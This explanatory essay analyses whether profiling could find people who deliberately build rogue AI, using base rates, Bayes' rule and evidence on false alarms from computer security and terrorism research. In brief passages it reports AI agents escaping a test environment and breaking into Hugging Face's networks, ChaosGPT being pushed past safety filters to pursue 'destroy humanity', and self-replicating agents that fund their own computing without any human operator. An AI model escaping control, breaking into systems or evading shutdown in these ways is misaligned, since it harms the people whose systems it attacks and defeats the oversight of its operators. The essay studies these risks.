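# Base rates and false alarms in profiling people who might build rogue AI

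## Who might build a rogue AI on purpose, and what would profiling them involve?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against human interests and that people can no longer stop or correct. A program that steals money until its operator switches it off is ordinary computer crime, and a harmless program that nobody can switch off isn't rogue either. In 2026, AI agents (systems that take actions by themselves in pursuit of a goal) got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Scientific American, the models behind them included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Commentators called the agents rogue, but they met only the first condition. *On the Loose*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stayed on OpenAI's own computers throughout.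 Someone could therefore still have shut the agents down.

Much of the writing about rogue AI deals with accidents like that break-in, which nobody at OpenAI wanted. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) sorts experts' fears into two broad paths, in which people either turn a very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Someone who built a rogue AI on purpose would combine the two by using an uncontrolled AI as a weapon. A deliberate builder is a person or small group that intends to create or release a rogue AI. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the more immediate danger is people who deliberately give capable agents the tools and access to cause harm.

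If such people exist, police, intelligence agencies or AI companies might try to find them before they act. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, raised the hope that advances in psychology, "brain-decoder technologies" or surveillance might one day identify individuals at risk of catastrophic violence. This kind of search is usually called profiling, which means inferring from people's behaviour or traits that they may be dangerous, before anyone has accused them of anything.

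### The people in question

Torres started from the observation that a catastrophe needs both a tool and an agent to use it, where an agent is anyone or anything able to choose its own actions. Scholars of human extinction had catalogued the tools but neglected the agents. A shorter article, *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016), illustrates the point with two imaginary worlds. In the first, nearly every citizen can get weapons powerful enough to end the world, but the citizens are peaceful. In the second, there is only one such weapon and only a quarter of the population can get it, but the population consists of psychopaths. Counting weapons alone makes the second world look safer, though it plainly is not.

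To work out which agents matter, Torres imagined a "doomsday button" within everyone's reach and asked who would press it. Anyone who pressed it to cause extinction would have to place no value on surviving and want everybody else dead. Few people meet both conditions. States want to go on existing, and so do most political terrorists. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not reclaim Northern Ireland by wiping out its inhabitants. The remaining candidates include apocalyptic believers, such as the members of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995; radical environmentalists who want humanity gone; and individuals with private grievances, like those who carry out school shootings. Torres found the aggrieved individuals especially worrying because they are arguably the most numerous. Torres knew of no notable group that had wanted both to die and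 to kill everyone.

A rogue AI is an odd sort of button, though, and this test lets too few people through. Someone who releases one may expect to survive, may expect it to behave well, or may not believe in the danger at all. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, drew up a looser list of who might make a "malevolent" AI. It has eleven entries:

- militaries, governments and corporations in pursuit of dominance or monopoly;
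- villains who want to take over the world, malicious hackers, and criminals who want a proxy to carry the risk and the blame;
- doomsday cults, depressed people seeking suicide by AI, and psychopaths after a place in the history books;
- people who deny that AI is risky and so ignore caution, and unethical AI safety researchers who want to justify their funding.

Pistono and Yampolskiy call their list of who might build a rogue AI very far from comprehensive. None of its entries is based on an actual case. A search through individuals' behaviour would not catch the militaries, governments and corporations on the list. The individuals fall into three groups: people who want destruction, people who think AI should replace humanity, and people who are merely reckless.

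**People who want destruction** have the most varied motives. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine some who seek justice for past genocides or environmental harm, some who want to end human suffering by ending human life, and some who enjoy feeling powerful. Their aims also vary, largely independently of motive. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes between killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, triggering a global war and causing extinction. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, add psychopaths and sociopaths, whom they put at around 3 percent of the population. Almost none of these hundreds of millions of people will ever try to end the world.

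**People who think AI should replace humanity** need not hate anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, the view that AIs are humanity's rightful heirs, and they quote the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who wrote that "we should not resist succession". Holding such a view is very different from releasing a rogue AI. Prominent people hold it publicly, so an investigator would learn little from hearing someone express it. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect some users to grow attached to chatbots and demand rights or autonomy for them, which could lead a well-meaning person to release a rogue AI.

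**Reckless people** may outnumber everyone else on these lists. Torres thought that far more people could cause a catastrophe by accident than would want to cause one deliberately, and illustrated the risk of accidents with invented figures. If 500 people in a world of 10 billion each had a doomsday button and a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by accident, the chance that at least one of them would do so within a decade would be about 99 percent. The calculation treats each person's accident as independent of the others, but it shows why looking only for malicious people could leave most of the danger in place.

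People who want to release self-sustaining AI agents fall between the reckless and the deliberate, and have become visible only recently. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents, which earn money, pay for their own computing and copy themselves between providers without needing continuing human involvement. *On the Loose* reports meetings with several people, some of them "quite well-resourced", who intend to release swarms of these agents, either as a kind of performance art or from a fanatical belief that mere computation can never be unsafe. This is one person's account, and it names nobody.

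Other developers work in the open. Conway Research's Automaton is an agent meant to fund, improve and replicate itself. Its creator, who signs the project's notes as Sigil, advertises it with the words "No human operator required". TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which Wen argued that it is safer to build such autonomy openly than behind closed doors. COAI Research's *Position*, by contrast, treats Automaton as a step towards the gradual disempowerment of humanity. The motives for building and deploying such agents are mostly unremarkable. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) says people deploy them "to earn", and *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), which draws on interviews with people involved in building them, found distrust of centralised AI among the reasons.

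Such developers intend one of the two things that make an AI rogue, that nobody can stop it, and leave the other to chance. They don't fit neatly into Critch and Tsimerman's scheme, which classifies "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans, by who intended it. A scenario is unintentional if nobody meant to kill. Otherwise it is assigned to the first of these that did: states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. If an artist released an uncontrollable swarm but wished nobody dead, any resulting omnicide would count as unintentional, or as omnicide by AI if the swarm came to intend the killing. Either way, it would fall outside the category for individuals, where one would expect to find the people a profile is supposed to catch.

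Actual cases are scarce, and the best known is ChaosGPT. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, an open-source project bypassed GPT-4's safety filters a month after the model's release in 2023 and turned it into an autonomous agent instructed to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". The agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets meant to influence people, but it could not carry out long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. It is unclear whether its maker was serious. ChaosGPT is an awkward precedent for profiling because its destructive aims were explicit but it posed almost no danger.

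The public record appears to contain no attempt from 2025 or 2026 to build an AI for mass destruction. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, since secret projects and classified investigations would not show up there. Still, anyone who draws up a profile today has no confirmed deliberate builder to model it on.

### What a builder would need, and what leaves traces

ChaosGPT's maker wanted to build a rogue AI, or pretended to, but lacked an adequate tool. Today that tool consists of a capable model, computers to run it on, and the skill to turn the model into an agent that survives.

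The easiest way to get a model is to download an open-weight one, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. No company then sees what the user does with it, and the download looks like those by students, start-ups and hobbyists. Stealing a closed model's weights is harder and leaves evidence of a break-in or a disloyal employee, though the victim may not notice it. A builder could also pay to use a closed model through its developer's service, but the developer would then have records of the conversations and could cut the agent off, so the agent would not be out of human control.

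Computing power is harder to hide. The strongest models need racks of specialised chips, and an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought it infeasible for now for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to copy itself from place to place. Hyperdimensional considers the spread of such agents inevitable, but treats the cost of computing as the one intrinsic limit on it. Someone who rents chips from an ordinary cloud company leaves behind an account, a payment and a record of use. But there are ways to leave less of a trail. Qu and colleagues note that controlling a cryptocurrency wallet requires a secret key but no verified identity, and that some providers of AI models and cloud computing already accept such payments. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes networks that sell computing to any buyer, including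 software, without an account. However, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites tests in which identity verification was a particular difficulty for models, which could rent cloud servers and write self-spreading programs but fell short of full replication.

Skill is the hardest trait to detect. The traces a skilled builder leaves, such as code, forum posts and test runs, resemble those of thousands of legitimate developers. Builders also need less skill each year because projects such as Automaton publish their code. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues still listed reliability over long tasks as one of the main barriers to an agent that could keep itself going, but according to Hyperdimensional, the leading systems may well have the necessary abilities already.

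### From indicator to action

Suppose a company that rents out computing power wants to find customers who might build rogue AI on purpose. It first chooses indicators, which are observable behaviours or traits that it treats as signs of danger. It might choose paying in cryptocurrency, using a model with its safety training removed, and publicly saying that humanity should make way for AI. A profile consists of these indicators and a rule for combining them, such as flagging any customer who shows at least two of the three.

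The company then collects the data. It already has payment records, but to learn its customers' opinions it would have to look at what they write elsewhere. A program applies the rule to every customer and flags those who match, which only marks them for further attention. An employee reviews each flagged customer and decides whether the suspicion is justified. The company may then drop the matter, keep watching the customer, close the account, or make a referral, which is a report about a named person to police or another authority for assessment.

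Mistakes made early in this sequence tend to go uncorrected. With no confirmed cases to learn from, profilers have to guess which indicators to use, and a reviewer who sees only the data that produced the flag has little basis for correcting a bad guess. Review helps when it adds new information, such as an interview or an innocent explanation for the payment.

Profiling starts with a whole population and no allegation, whereas an investigation starts with a specific tip. If an engineer's colleague reports that the engineer copied a model's weights and talked of releasing them, police can check whether that is true. Restrictions on tools also differ from profiling because they limit what anyone can obtain and don't require guessing who is dangerous, though Hendrycks and colleagues would pair them with identity checks on customers. Warning systems for AI monitor machines rather than people.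 The indicators in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* are things that AI systems do, such as acquiring resources without permission or acting to preserve themselves.

A profile can produce a false alarm, by flagging someone who is not dangerous, or a miss, by failing to flag someone who is. With the same indicators, a company that loosens its rule to reduce misses will usually get more false alarms, and one that tightens the rule will usually get more misses. The number of each also depends on the base rate, which is the share of the screened population who are dangerous. The base rate depends on who is screened, whatever profile is used. It would be far higher among people caught stealing model weights than among everyone who has ever downloaded a model. Nobody knows the base rate for deliberate builders, though it must be very low in any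 large population.

All of these counts depend on whom the search is meant to find. Suppose a developer publishes an agent designed to run without a human operator, argues openly that this is the safe way to proceed, and wishes nobody harm. Flagging that developer is a false alarm if the search is for people who want destruction, but correct if it is for anyone who would release an AI that nobody can stop. The second definition also raises the base rate, because it includes artists and entrepreneurs as well as would-be mass murderers. An agency that doesn't choose a definition beforehand could later count the flag as either correct or a false alarm.

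## How rare are such people, and why does rarity make most alarms false?

Nobody has counted deliberate builders of rogue AI. The nearest thing to an estimate concerns a different group, people who would destroy civilisation if they had the means. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a technology that lets almost anyone destroy a city, and called the people who would use it even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He thought it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of 8 billion, that would be more than 8,000 people.

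The figure rests on an argument rather than a survey or count of attacks. Bostrom assumed that a randomly selected person has some small chance of wanting such destruction, whether out of hatred, revenge, delusion, a plan for extortion or curiosity. By the law of large numbers, the number of such people in a large population will be close to the population multiplied by that chance. But the argument doesn't establish what the chance is. If it is one in a million, the world contains about 8,000 such people, and if it is one in a billion, about eight. Bostrom also expected fewer people to be willing to cause greater harm, and wrote in a note that far fewer would use nuclear weapons than hack maliciously. However, Bostrom thought that one such attack would make the idea more prominent everywhere, so the number could rise after the first case.

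Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, started from the same law but claimed a much smaller minimum. They thought it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people would decide to exterminate humanity. Taken literally, a handful is about one person in a billion. The two figures don't contradict each other, since both are minimums and exterminating humanity is a more demanding goal than destroying a city, but they still differ by a factor of about a thousand. Kallenborn and Ackerman expected groups with this aim to be much rarer than individuals, because all the members would have to share an ideology that called for it.

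David Althaus, who has written about malevolent people in positions of power, was once asked in an online discussion for research on how many people want to kill everyone, and knew of none. Past attacks are a poor substitute for such research because, as Torres noted, some people would become dangerous only once world-destroying tools were widely available. Torres's example is negative utilitarians, who believe that morality's ultimate aim is to minimise suffering. Some versions of this view seem to recommend a world with nobody left to suffer. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had adopted negative utilitarianism as its platform. That could mean that its adherents are harmless, or that they have never had the means to act on it.

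### How the number moves

With a loose enough definition, the number of such people rises from thousands to millions. Verasight's *About seven in ten reject the idea that American society should be torn down* (2025) reports a survey of 1,000 US adults in which 14 percent agreed that American society should be "burned to the ground", and 4 percent agreed strongly. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* describes a 2021 study of some 5,000 Americans by the political scientist Kevin Arceneaux and colleagues, who found that about 15 percent were drawn to chaos, meaning that they wanted to destroy the established order and start again. Counting only the 4 percent who strongly agreed in the Verasight survey would give about ten million American adults, a share 40,000 times Bostrom's one in a million. But agreeing with a survey statement takes little effort, and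 hardly any of these people will ever try to destroy anything.

The number also depends on the starting population. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modelled the danger using E, the number of people or other actors able to end civilisation, and P, the chance per year that any given one of them does. If they act independently, civilisation survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(E × y), and has an even chance of lasting about 0.7/(E × P) years. To estimate E, Sotos counted more than 1.5 million people who had published on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, but only about 180,000 of them had appeared on five or more papers.

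P is not based on such data. Sotos cites an earlier model in which Cooper simply assumed that each person has a one in 10 million chance per year of releasing a catastrophic biological agent. If that rate applied to all 1.5 million authors, one would expect a release about every six years. If it applied only to the 180,000 more experienced authors, one would expect a release about every 56 years. Sotos's P also covers accidents, so even a correct value would overstate the number of people who would release an agent deliberately.

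Cost can shrink the population much further. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) counts 2,755 people and families with a billion dollars, which might pay for the scientists and equipment needed to engineer a plague, and 228 with ten billion. If a rogue AI cost a billion dollars to build, and only one in a million people wanted to build one, almost certainly nobody on that list would want to. Kallenborn and Ackerman make a similar point about superintelligence, meaning AI better than humans at every cognitive task. Terrorists will struggle to get it if building it takes a massive data centre, unless one of them already works there, but far more people could try if it takes a laptop and a cloud connection.

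Multiplying the number of capable people by the share of all people who are willing can underestimate how many are both, because willingness may be more common among the capable than among everyone else. Some people learn a skill because they intend to misuse it, a case that Sotos treats by setting P to 1.

One in a million could be too high for deliberate builders, because many people in Bostrom's residual would never touch AI. It could also be too low, because the residual leaves out people who may still be deliberate builders, such as an artist who releases an unstoppable swarm or someone who wants AI to replace humanity peacefully. The figure isn't a measurement, but it is useful for working out what a search would produce.

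### What a flag is worth

Suppose a population of 10 million contains 10 deliberate builders, or one in a million. Suppose also, very generously, that a test flags 99 percent of builders (its sensitivity) and only 1 percent of harmless people (its false alarm rate).

The test flags 9.9 builders on average, or about 10. It also flags 1 percent of the other 9,999,990 people, or about 100,000. So about 10 of the roughly 100,010 flagged people are builders. The test's precision, the share of flagged people who are dangerous, is about 1 in 10,000.

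Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence changes a probability, gives the general formula. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The top of the fraction is the share of the whole population that the test flags correctly. The bottom adds the share that it flags wrongly. With a base rate of one in a million, the top is 0.00000099, while the bottom is about 0.01 because almost everyone is harmless and the test wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless people.

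The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flagged person is a builder equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, s/f, which is how many times more common a flag is among builders than among harmless people. For this test it is 99. The odds that a given person is a builder are 1 to 999,999 before the test and about 1 to 10,100 after a flag. The flag makes a person about 99 times more likely to be a builder, but the chance is still small because builders are so rare.

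A flagged person would have an even chance of being a builder only if the likelihood ratio were 999,999, or about a million. Better sensitivity can't achieve this, since raising it from 99 to 100 percent adds only a tenth of a builder to the list on average. Even a test that caught every builder would need a false alarm rate of one in a million, or 10 false alarms in the entire population.

Because builders are so rare, we learn little from a claim that a profile is "99 percent accurate". A program that flagged nobody would be right about 9,999,990 of the 10 million people, which would make it 99.9999 percent accurate even though it never found a builder.

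People often ignore how rare something is when judging how likely it is, a mistake psychologists call the base rate fallacy. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* retells an example by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which a neighbour describes a man as shy, tidy and fond of detail. Most people guess that he is a librarian rather than a farmer, though farmers outnumber librarians in the United States by more than 11 to one. An investigator could make the same error by noticing how well a flagged customer fits the profile and forgetting how many harmless customers fit it too.

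An error rate near 1 percent is realistic for some kinds of screening. At the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff, according to Scientific American, Welsh police used facial recognition to compare about 170,000 fans with pictures of people they were looking for. The software flagged 2,470 people, and 2,297 of these flags were false alarms. About 1.4 percent of the fans were wrongly flagged, but these errors made up 93 percent of all flags. The police also had an easier task than anyone looking for people who might build rogue AI, because they were searching for specific faces. The same arithmetic applies to polygraph tests of government employees and to any other search for rare people.

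Nobody knows the base rate for deliberate builders, so the table shows the results at different base rates. The table uses the same test and the same population of 10 million.

| Builders in the population | Builders flagged | Harmless people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 100,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 99,990 | about 1 in 100 |
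| 100,000 | 99,000 | 99,000 | 1 in 2 |

The number of false alarms barely depends on the number of builders, so an agency could predict it before starting, without knowing whether the population contained any. With this test, half of the flags are right only when 1 percent of the population are builders, which is hard to believe of any large group of ordinary people.

### More tests

One way to reduce false alarms is to test the flagged people again. If a second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it clears 99 percent of the 100,000 harmless people and leaves about 1,000. A third such test leaves about 10. Each test misses 1 percent of the builders, so an average of 9.7 remain after all three. The final list has about 20 names, about half of them builders. The three likelihood ratios multiply to 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299, just short of the million needed for even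 odds.

Doctors rely on the same effect when they test only people who already have symptoms. As Scientific American explains, the disease is far more common among people with a distinctive rash and a high fever than in the general public, so a positive result for one of them is more likely to be correct.

Combining tests works this well only if their mistakes are independent. The imaginary computing company's three indicators are paying in cryptocurrency, using a model without its safety training, and saying in public that humanity should make way for AI. A harmless hobbyist who does one of these is probably more likely to do the others, since all three are common in the same online circles. Suppose that each test still flags 1 percent of harmless people when used alone, but that a harmless person flagged by one has a 50 percent chance of being flagged by the next. The second test then leaves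 50,000 harmless people and the third leaves 25,000. About 1 flag in 2,600 is right, instead of the 1 in 2 for independent tests. If the later tests flagged all the same harmless people as the first, they would remove none of them.

New information from an interview or a search of someone's computer can break this pattern, but getting it costs much more per person than running a program. An agency may also need legal grounds, and a flag with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right cannot provide them.

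### A higher threshold

Many profiles produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a person is flagged. Engineers plot the trade-off between misses and false alarms as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the sensitivity and the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The curve runs from a threshold that flags nobody, where both rates are zero, to one that flags everybody, where both are 100 percent. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates a loose rule with one that classifies everything with a large red nose as a clown, which detects every clown but also raises a false alarm for Rudolph the reindeer.

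How much a higher threshold helps depends on how well the score separates the two groups. Suppose builders' scores and harmless people's scores follow bell curves of the same width. For the test with 99 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false alarm rate, raising the threshold until only one harmless person in a million exceeded it would still catch 46 percent of the builders. The list would shrink from 100,010 names to about 15, and four or five of them would be builders.

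Suppose a weaker test starts with 80 percent sensitivity and a 10 percent false alarm rate, which would still be impressive for predicting what people will do. At the same strict threshold, it catches only 0.4 percent of builders. If the population includes 10 builders, the test has about a 4 percent chance of finding at least one.

Real scores may not follow a bell curve out to the one-in-a-million mark. The highest scorers on a profile for rogue AI builders would probably include safety researchers who build dangerous agents to study them, novelists doing research, and people who enjoy shocking others online. If these people score higher than actual rogue AI builders, raising the threshold will exclude the actual builders from the flagged group first.

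It is also hard to know where to set the threshold. To show with 95 percent confidence that a test flags fewer than one harmless person in a million, its makers would have to run it on about 3 million people known to be harmless without a single flag. They could not measure its sensitivity at all, because there are no confirmed builders of rogue AI to test it on.

### The same problem in computer security

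Rare events cause the same problem in computer security, where intrusion detection systems search a network's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about 10 records. The base rate is therefore about 20 in a million, 20 times the rate in the example of the 10 builders.

Axelsson then applied Bayes' rule. With a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, and a system that misses nothing, 66 percent of alarms are real. If the system catches 70 percent of intrusions instead, the figure falls only to 58 percent. But if the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2 percent of alarms are real, even when the system misses nothing. The false alarm rate therefore limits such a system much more than the share of attacks it catches.

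The systems that others had tested by 2000 mostly fell short of Axelsson's requirement. Several had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher, so between one alarm in 10 and one in 1,000 would have been real. Some of the best came close, including systems that looked for the signatures of known attacks. In one evaluation, however, the detection rates of signature-based systems dropped sharply on new attacks. Systems that looked for anything unusual could in principle catch new attacks, but the ones Axelsson reviewed had far too many false alarms. A profile for deliberate builders would have to work more like these systems, because there are no earlier builders to take a signature from.

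Axelsson also considered how people respond to false alarms. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most people lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false. At 2 percent precision, Axelsson expected staff to stop caring about the alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the system useless, so it proposes rules for how long to wait before responding.

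### Can a program at least rank people?

The best-known use of this arithmetic against a security programme is *Data Mining for Terrorists* (2006), by the security expert Bruce Schneier. Data mining means searching large collections of records for patterns. Schneier supposed that Americans produce a trillion events a year, such as emails, phone calls and purchases, and that 10 of these are terrorists plotting. He imagined a system that wrongly flags only one innocent event in 100 and misses only one plot in 1,000. It would still generate a billion false alarms for every real plot, or 27 million a day. Even if it wrongly flagged only one innocent event in a million, the police would have about 2,750 false alarms to investigate every day.

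Schneier thought data mining worked well against credit card fraud. About 1 percent of the 900 million cards in the United States were stolen and misused each year, thieves tended to buy similar things, and a false alarm led only to a phone call to the cardholder. Terrorist plots are very rare and have no well-defined profile, and false alarms lead to expensive investigations of innocent people. People who would deliberately build rogue AI are even rarer and harder to profile, since there have at least been real terrorists to study.

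Some of Schneier's numbers are unfair to data mining. A reader complained under the essay that the comparison was rigged because it counted cards for fraud but single events for terrorism, and the reader had a point. A plot would leave many traces, and a sensible system would combine them into one judgement about each person. If that system judged 300 million people once each, an error rate of 1 percent would produce 3 million false alarms instead of 10 billion. That is far fewer, but still too many for the police to investigate each person in depth.

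In *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Schneier endorsed a calculation by the professor Floyd Rudmin, who used Bayes' rule to argue that mass surveillance could not find terrorists unless terrorists were far more common and the methods far more accurate. Slashdot's *Anti-Terrorist Data Mining Doesn't Work Very Well* reports that in 2008 the US National Research Council called the automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable".

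A data analyst answered Schneier in a 2010 blog post, SmartData Collective's *Data Mining and Terrorism… Counterpoint*. The analyst agreed with all of the arithmetic and thought it naive to expect a computer to pick out unknown terrorists reliably. But the analyst pointed out that many such systems give probabilities rather than verdicts, and their owners use them to decide where to look first, as marketers do when they sort a list of names by how likely each person is to respond to an offer. On this view, Schneier's argument refuted a system that decides who is guilty, which no sensible person would build.

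The reply is right that flagging someone need not mean reaching a final judgment about them. A reader of Schneier's essay made a related point about medicine, where a cheap screening test picks out the likely cases and a more careful test then sorts them, though the reader thought the first step useless for terrorism. Whether ranking works for people who might build rogue AI depends on how much labour the second step takes and how well it sorts them.

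If an agency can review only 1,000 of the 100,010 flagged people and picks them at random, it has about a 1 in 10 chance of including even one builder. A ranking has to do much better than that, by placing builders in the top 1 percent of people who already look suspicious. A marketer can check a ranking of likely customers within weeks by seeing who buys, but an agency looking for 10 builders among 10 million people could use a worthless ranking for years without finding out.

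Now suppose that the agency has a reviewer spend one hour on each person the program flags. Anyone the reviewer still suspects gets a 40-hour investigation that always reaches the truth. A full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year. The table compares a reviewer with strong judgement (99 percent sensitivity, 1 percent false alarms) to one with fair judgement (80 percent sensitivity, 10 percent false alarms), and assumes that the program and the reviewer make independent mistakes.

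| Program | Reviewer | People reviewed | People investigated | Staff-years | Builders found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 100,000 | 1,000 | 78 | 9.8 |
| Strong | Fair | 100,000 | 10,000 | 280 | 7.9 |
| Fair | Fair | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 2,800 | 6.4 |

In the first case the ranking reply succeeds. Seventy-eight staff-years is a modest amount of work for finding nearly every builder in a population the size of Portugal's, and a government that took the danger seriously would do it. In the last case, the agency investigates 100,000 people in depth to find six or seven builders, which takes more than 400 staff-years per builder. Screening a population of a billion once, with the same base rate, would take about 280,000 staff-years, and the agency would have to repeat the screening as people changed and new ones joined.

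Even these figures overstate how well reviewers would do. At one hour per person, a reviewer checking the people the strong program flags would come across a builder about once every five and a half years. A reviewer who cleared everyone without reading the files would be right 99.99 percent of the time, and would probably not learn of a mistake until a builder acted.

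## Do any behaviours set dangerous people apart?

To rank people by danger, a program or a reviewer needs indicators that are much more common among dangerous people than among harmless ones. There are no confirmed builders of rogue AI to study, so the closest evidence concerns terrorists who planned their attacks alone. Researchers have catalogued these terrorists' lives in detail. Like a solitary builder, they often had no organisation whose messages an agency could intercept.

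A profile needs data on people who are not attackers as well as on those who are. If half of all attackers had money troubles, an investigator would still have to know how common money troubles are among other people. According to CREST, a British research centre on security threats, few studies make this comparison, so it is hard to know how reliable the supposed indicators are.

### The Base Rate Study

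In *The Base Rate Study* (2020), Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues made what they believed was the first attempt to measure how common these indicators are in the general population. They started from a dataset of 125 lone-actor terrorists who had planned or carried out attacks in the United States, Europe or Australia between 1990 and 2015. Coders had searched court papers, news reports and biographies for more than 200 behaviours and experiences in each case. Clemmow and colleagues turned most of these into survey questions, leaving out items such as preparing a bomb. They put the questions to 2,108 people aged 18 to 50 in Britain, the United States and Western Europe, recruited through Prolific, an online panel that pays research participants.

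Few people like to admit to contact with extremists, so the survey tested two ways of asking about sensitive matters. In one group, 706 people answered direct questions. The other 1,402 answered through a method meant to encourage honesty, in which they saw lists of statements and reported only how many applied to them. Half of them saw lists of five innocuous statements, and the other half saw the same lists with one sensitive statement added. If the second half's average count is higher by 0.1, the sensitive statement should apply to about 10 percent of them.

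The indirect method failed. For 17 of the 25 sensitive items, the longer list produced a lower average, which gave impossible negative estimates, such as minus 40 percent for online contact with extremists. Clemmow and colleagues therefore relied on the direct answers from 706 people. Of these people, 19.6 percent had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda, 12.8 percent had expressed a desire to hurt others, and 7.1 percent had searched online for extremist material.

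The terrorists were more likely than the respondents to be unemployed or to have a criminal conviction, a history of substance abuse, military experience or a diagnosed mental disorder. The respondents were more likely to have children and to have gone to university. But they were also more likely to report some of the hardships that people often blame for radicalisation, including bullying, chronic stress, financial problems and a death in the family.

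Exposure to extremism distinguished the terrorists from the respondents better than ordinary background traits did. The terrorists averaged 2.66 of the sensitive indicators of exposure to extremism, compared with 0.72 for the respondents. The averages for the less sensitive background traits were almost identical, at 5.66 and 5.63. Clemmow and colleagues concluded that the two groups differ measurably but that no single factor predicts violent extremism.

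These comparisons are rough. The panel members were volunteers with an average age of 30, and they did not represent the general population. Some probably hid things even in an anonymous survey, and because the indirect method failed, there is no way to tell how many. The terrorists were not surveyed. Their data came from public sources, in which it is hard to distinguish a missing fact from an absent trait. A journalist is unlikely to report that someone once broke a promise to the attacker, so the respondents may appear to have had more hardship partly because journalists leave such details out. Almost 98 percent of the terrorists were men, compared with 45 percent of the respondents, so some of the differences between the groups may be differences between men and women.

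### The most that one indicator can tell

The survey answers also put an upper limit on how useful each indicator can be, even without data on terrorists. If every attacker showed an indicator, its likelihood ratio would be 1 divided by the share of harmless people who show it, and it can't be higher than that. Almost all the respondents were harmless, so an indicator that 12.8 percent of them showed has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.128, or about 7.8.

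In a search for one person in a million, even odds require a likelihood ratio of a million, about 128,000 times the ceiling of 7.8. In a population of 10 million with 10 attackers, an agency that flagged everyone who had expressed a desire to hurt others would flag about 1.28 million harmless people and at most 10 attackers.

The table shows the same calculation for other survey answers. The last column gives the result if one person in a million is an attacker and every attacker shows the indicator.

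| Indicator | Respondents who showed it | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Best possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged with an extremist group's propaganda | 19.6% | 5.1 | 1 in 196,000 |
| Expressed a desire to hurt others | 12.8% | 7.8 | 1 in 128,000 |
| Interacted with extremists online | 10.9% | 9.2 | 1 in 109,000 |
| Searched online for extremist material | 7.1% | 14 | 1 in 71,000 |
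| Had access to a stockpile of weapons | 3.3% | 30 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Had a criminal conviction | 2.6% | 38 | 1 in 26,000 |

The figures for real attackers are well below these ceilings. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) examined 55 lone actors and found that about a third had voiced a desire to commit an unspecified attack. Dividing that share by the 12.8 percent of survey respondents who had expressed a desire to hurt others gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. This ratio is rough because the two questions are not identical.

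The rarer a behaviour is in the general population, the higher its likelihood ratio can be. Only one of the 706 respondents had joined an extremist group, whereas 31 percent of the lone actors studied by Schuurman and colleagues had belonged to a radical, extremist or terrorist group at some point. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 220, but because the estimate rests on a single respondent, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to several thousand. At 220, about one flag in 4,600 would be correct. This is far better than anything in the table, but an agency that relied on group membership would miss more than two thirds of the attackers.

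Indicators can also be combined. If seven independent indicators each had a likelihood ratio of 7.8, their combined ratio would exceed a million, but every attacker would have to show all seven. These indicators are also not independent, since someone who searches for extremist material is more likely to come across extremist propaganda.

CREST's *Risky business*, a commentary from the research project that assembled the 125 cases, lists gender, criminal history and connections to radical peers as the markers most reliably associated with violent extremism. Since about half of all people are men, being a man has a likelihood ratio of about 2. The commentary also warns that the same indicator can mean different things for different people. Psychological distress sometimes seemed to raise the risk, but at other times seemed to lower it, perhaps because a depressed person stays at home and meets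 fewer extremists.

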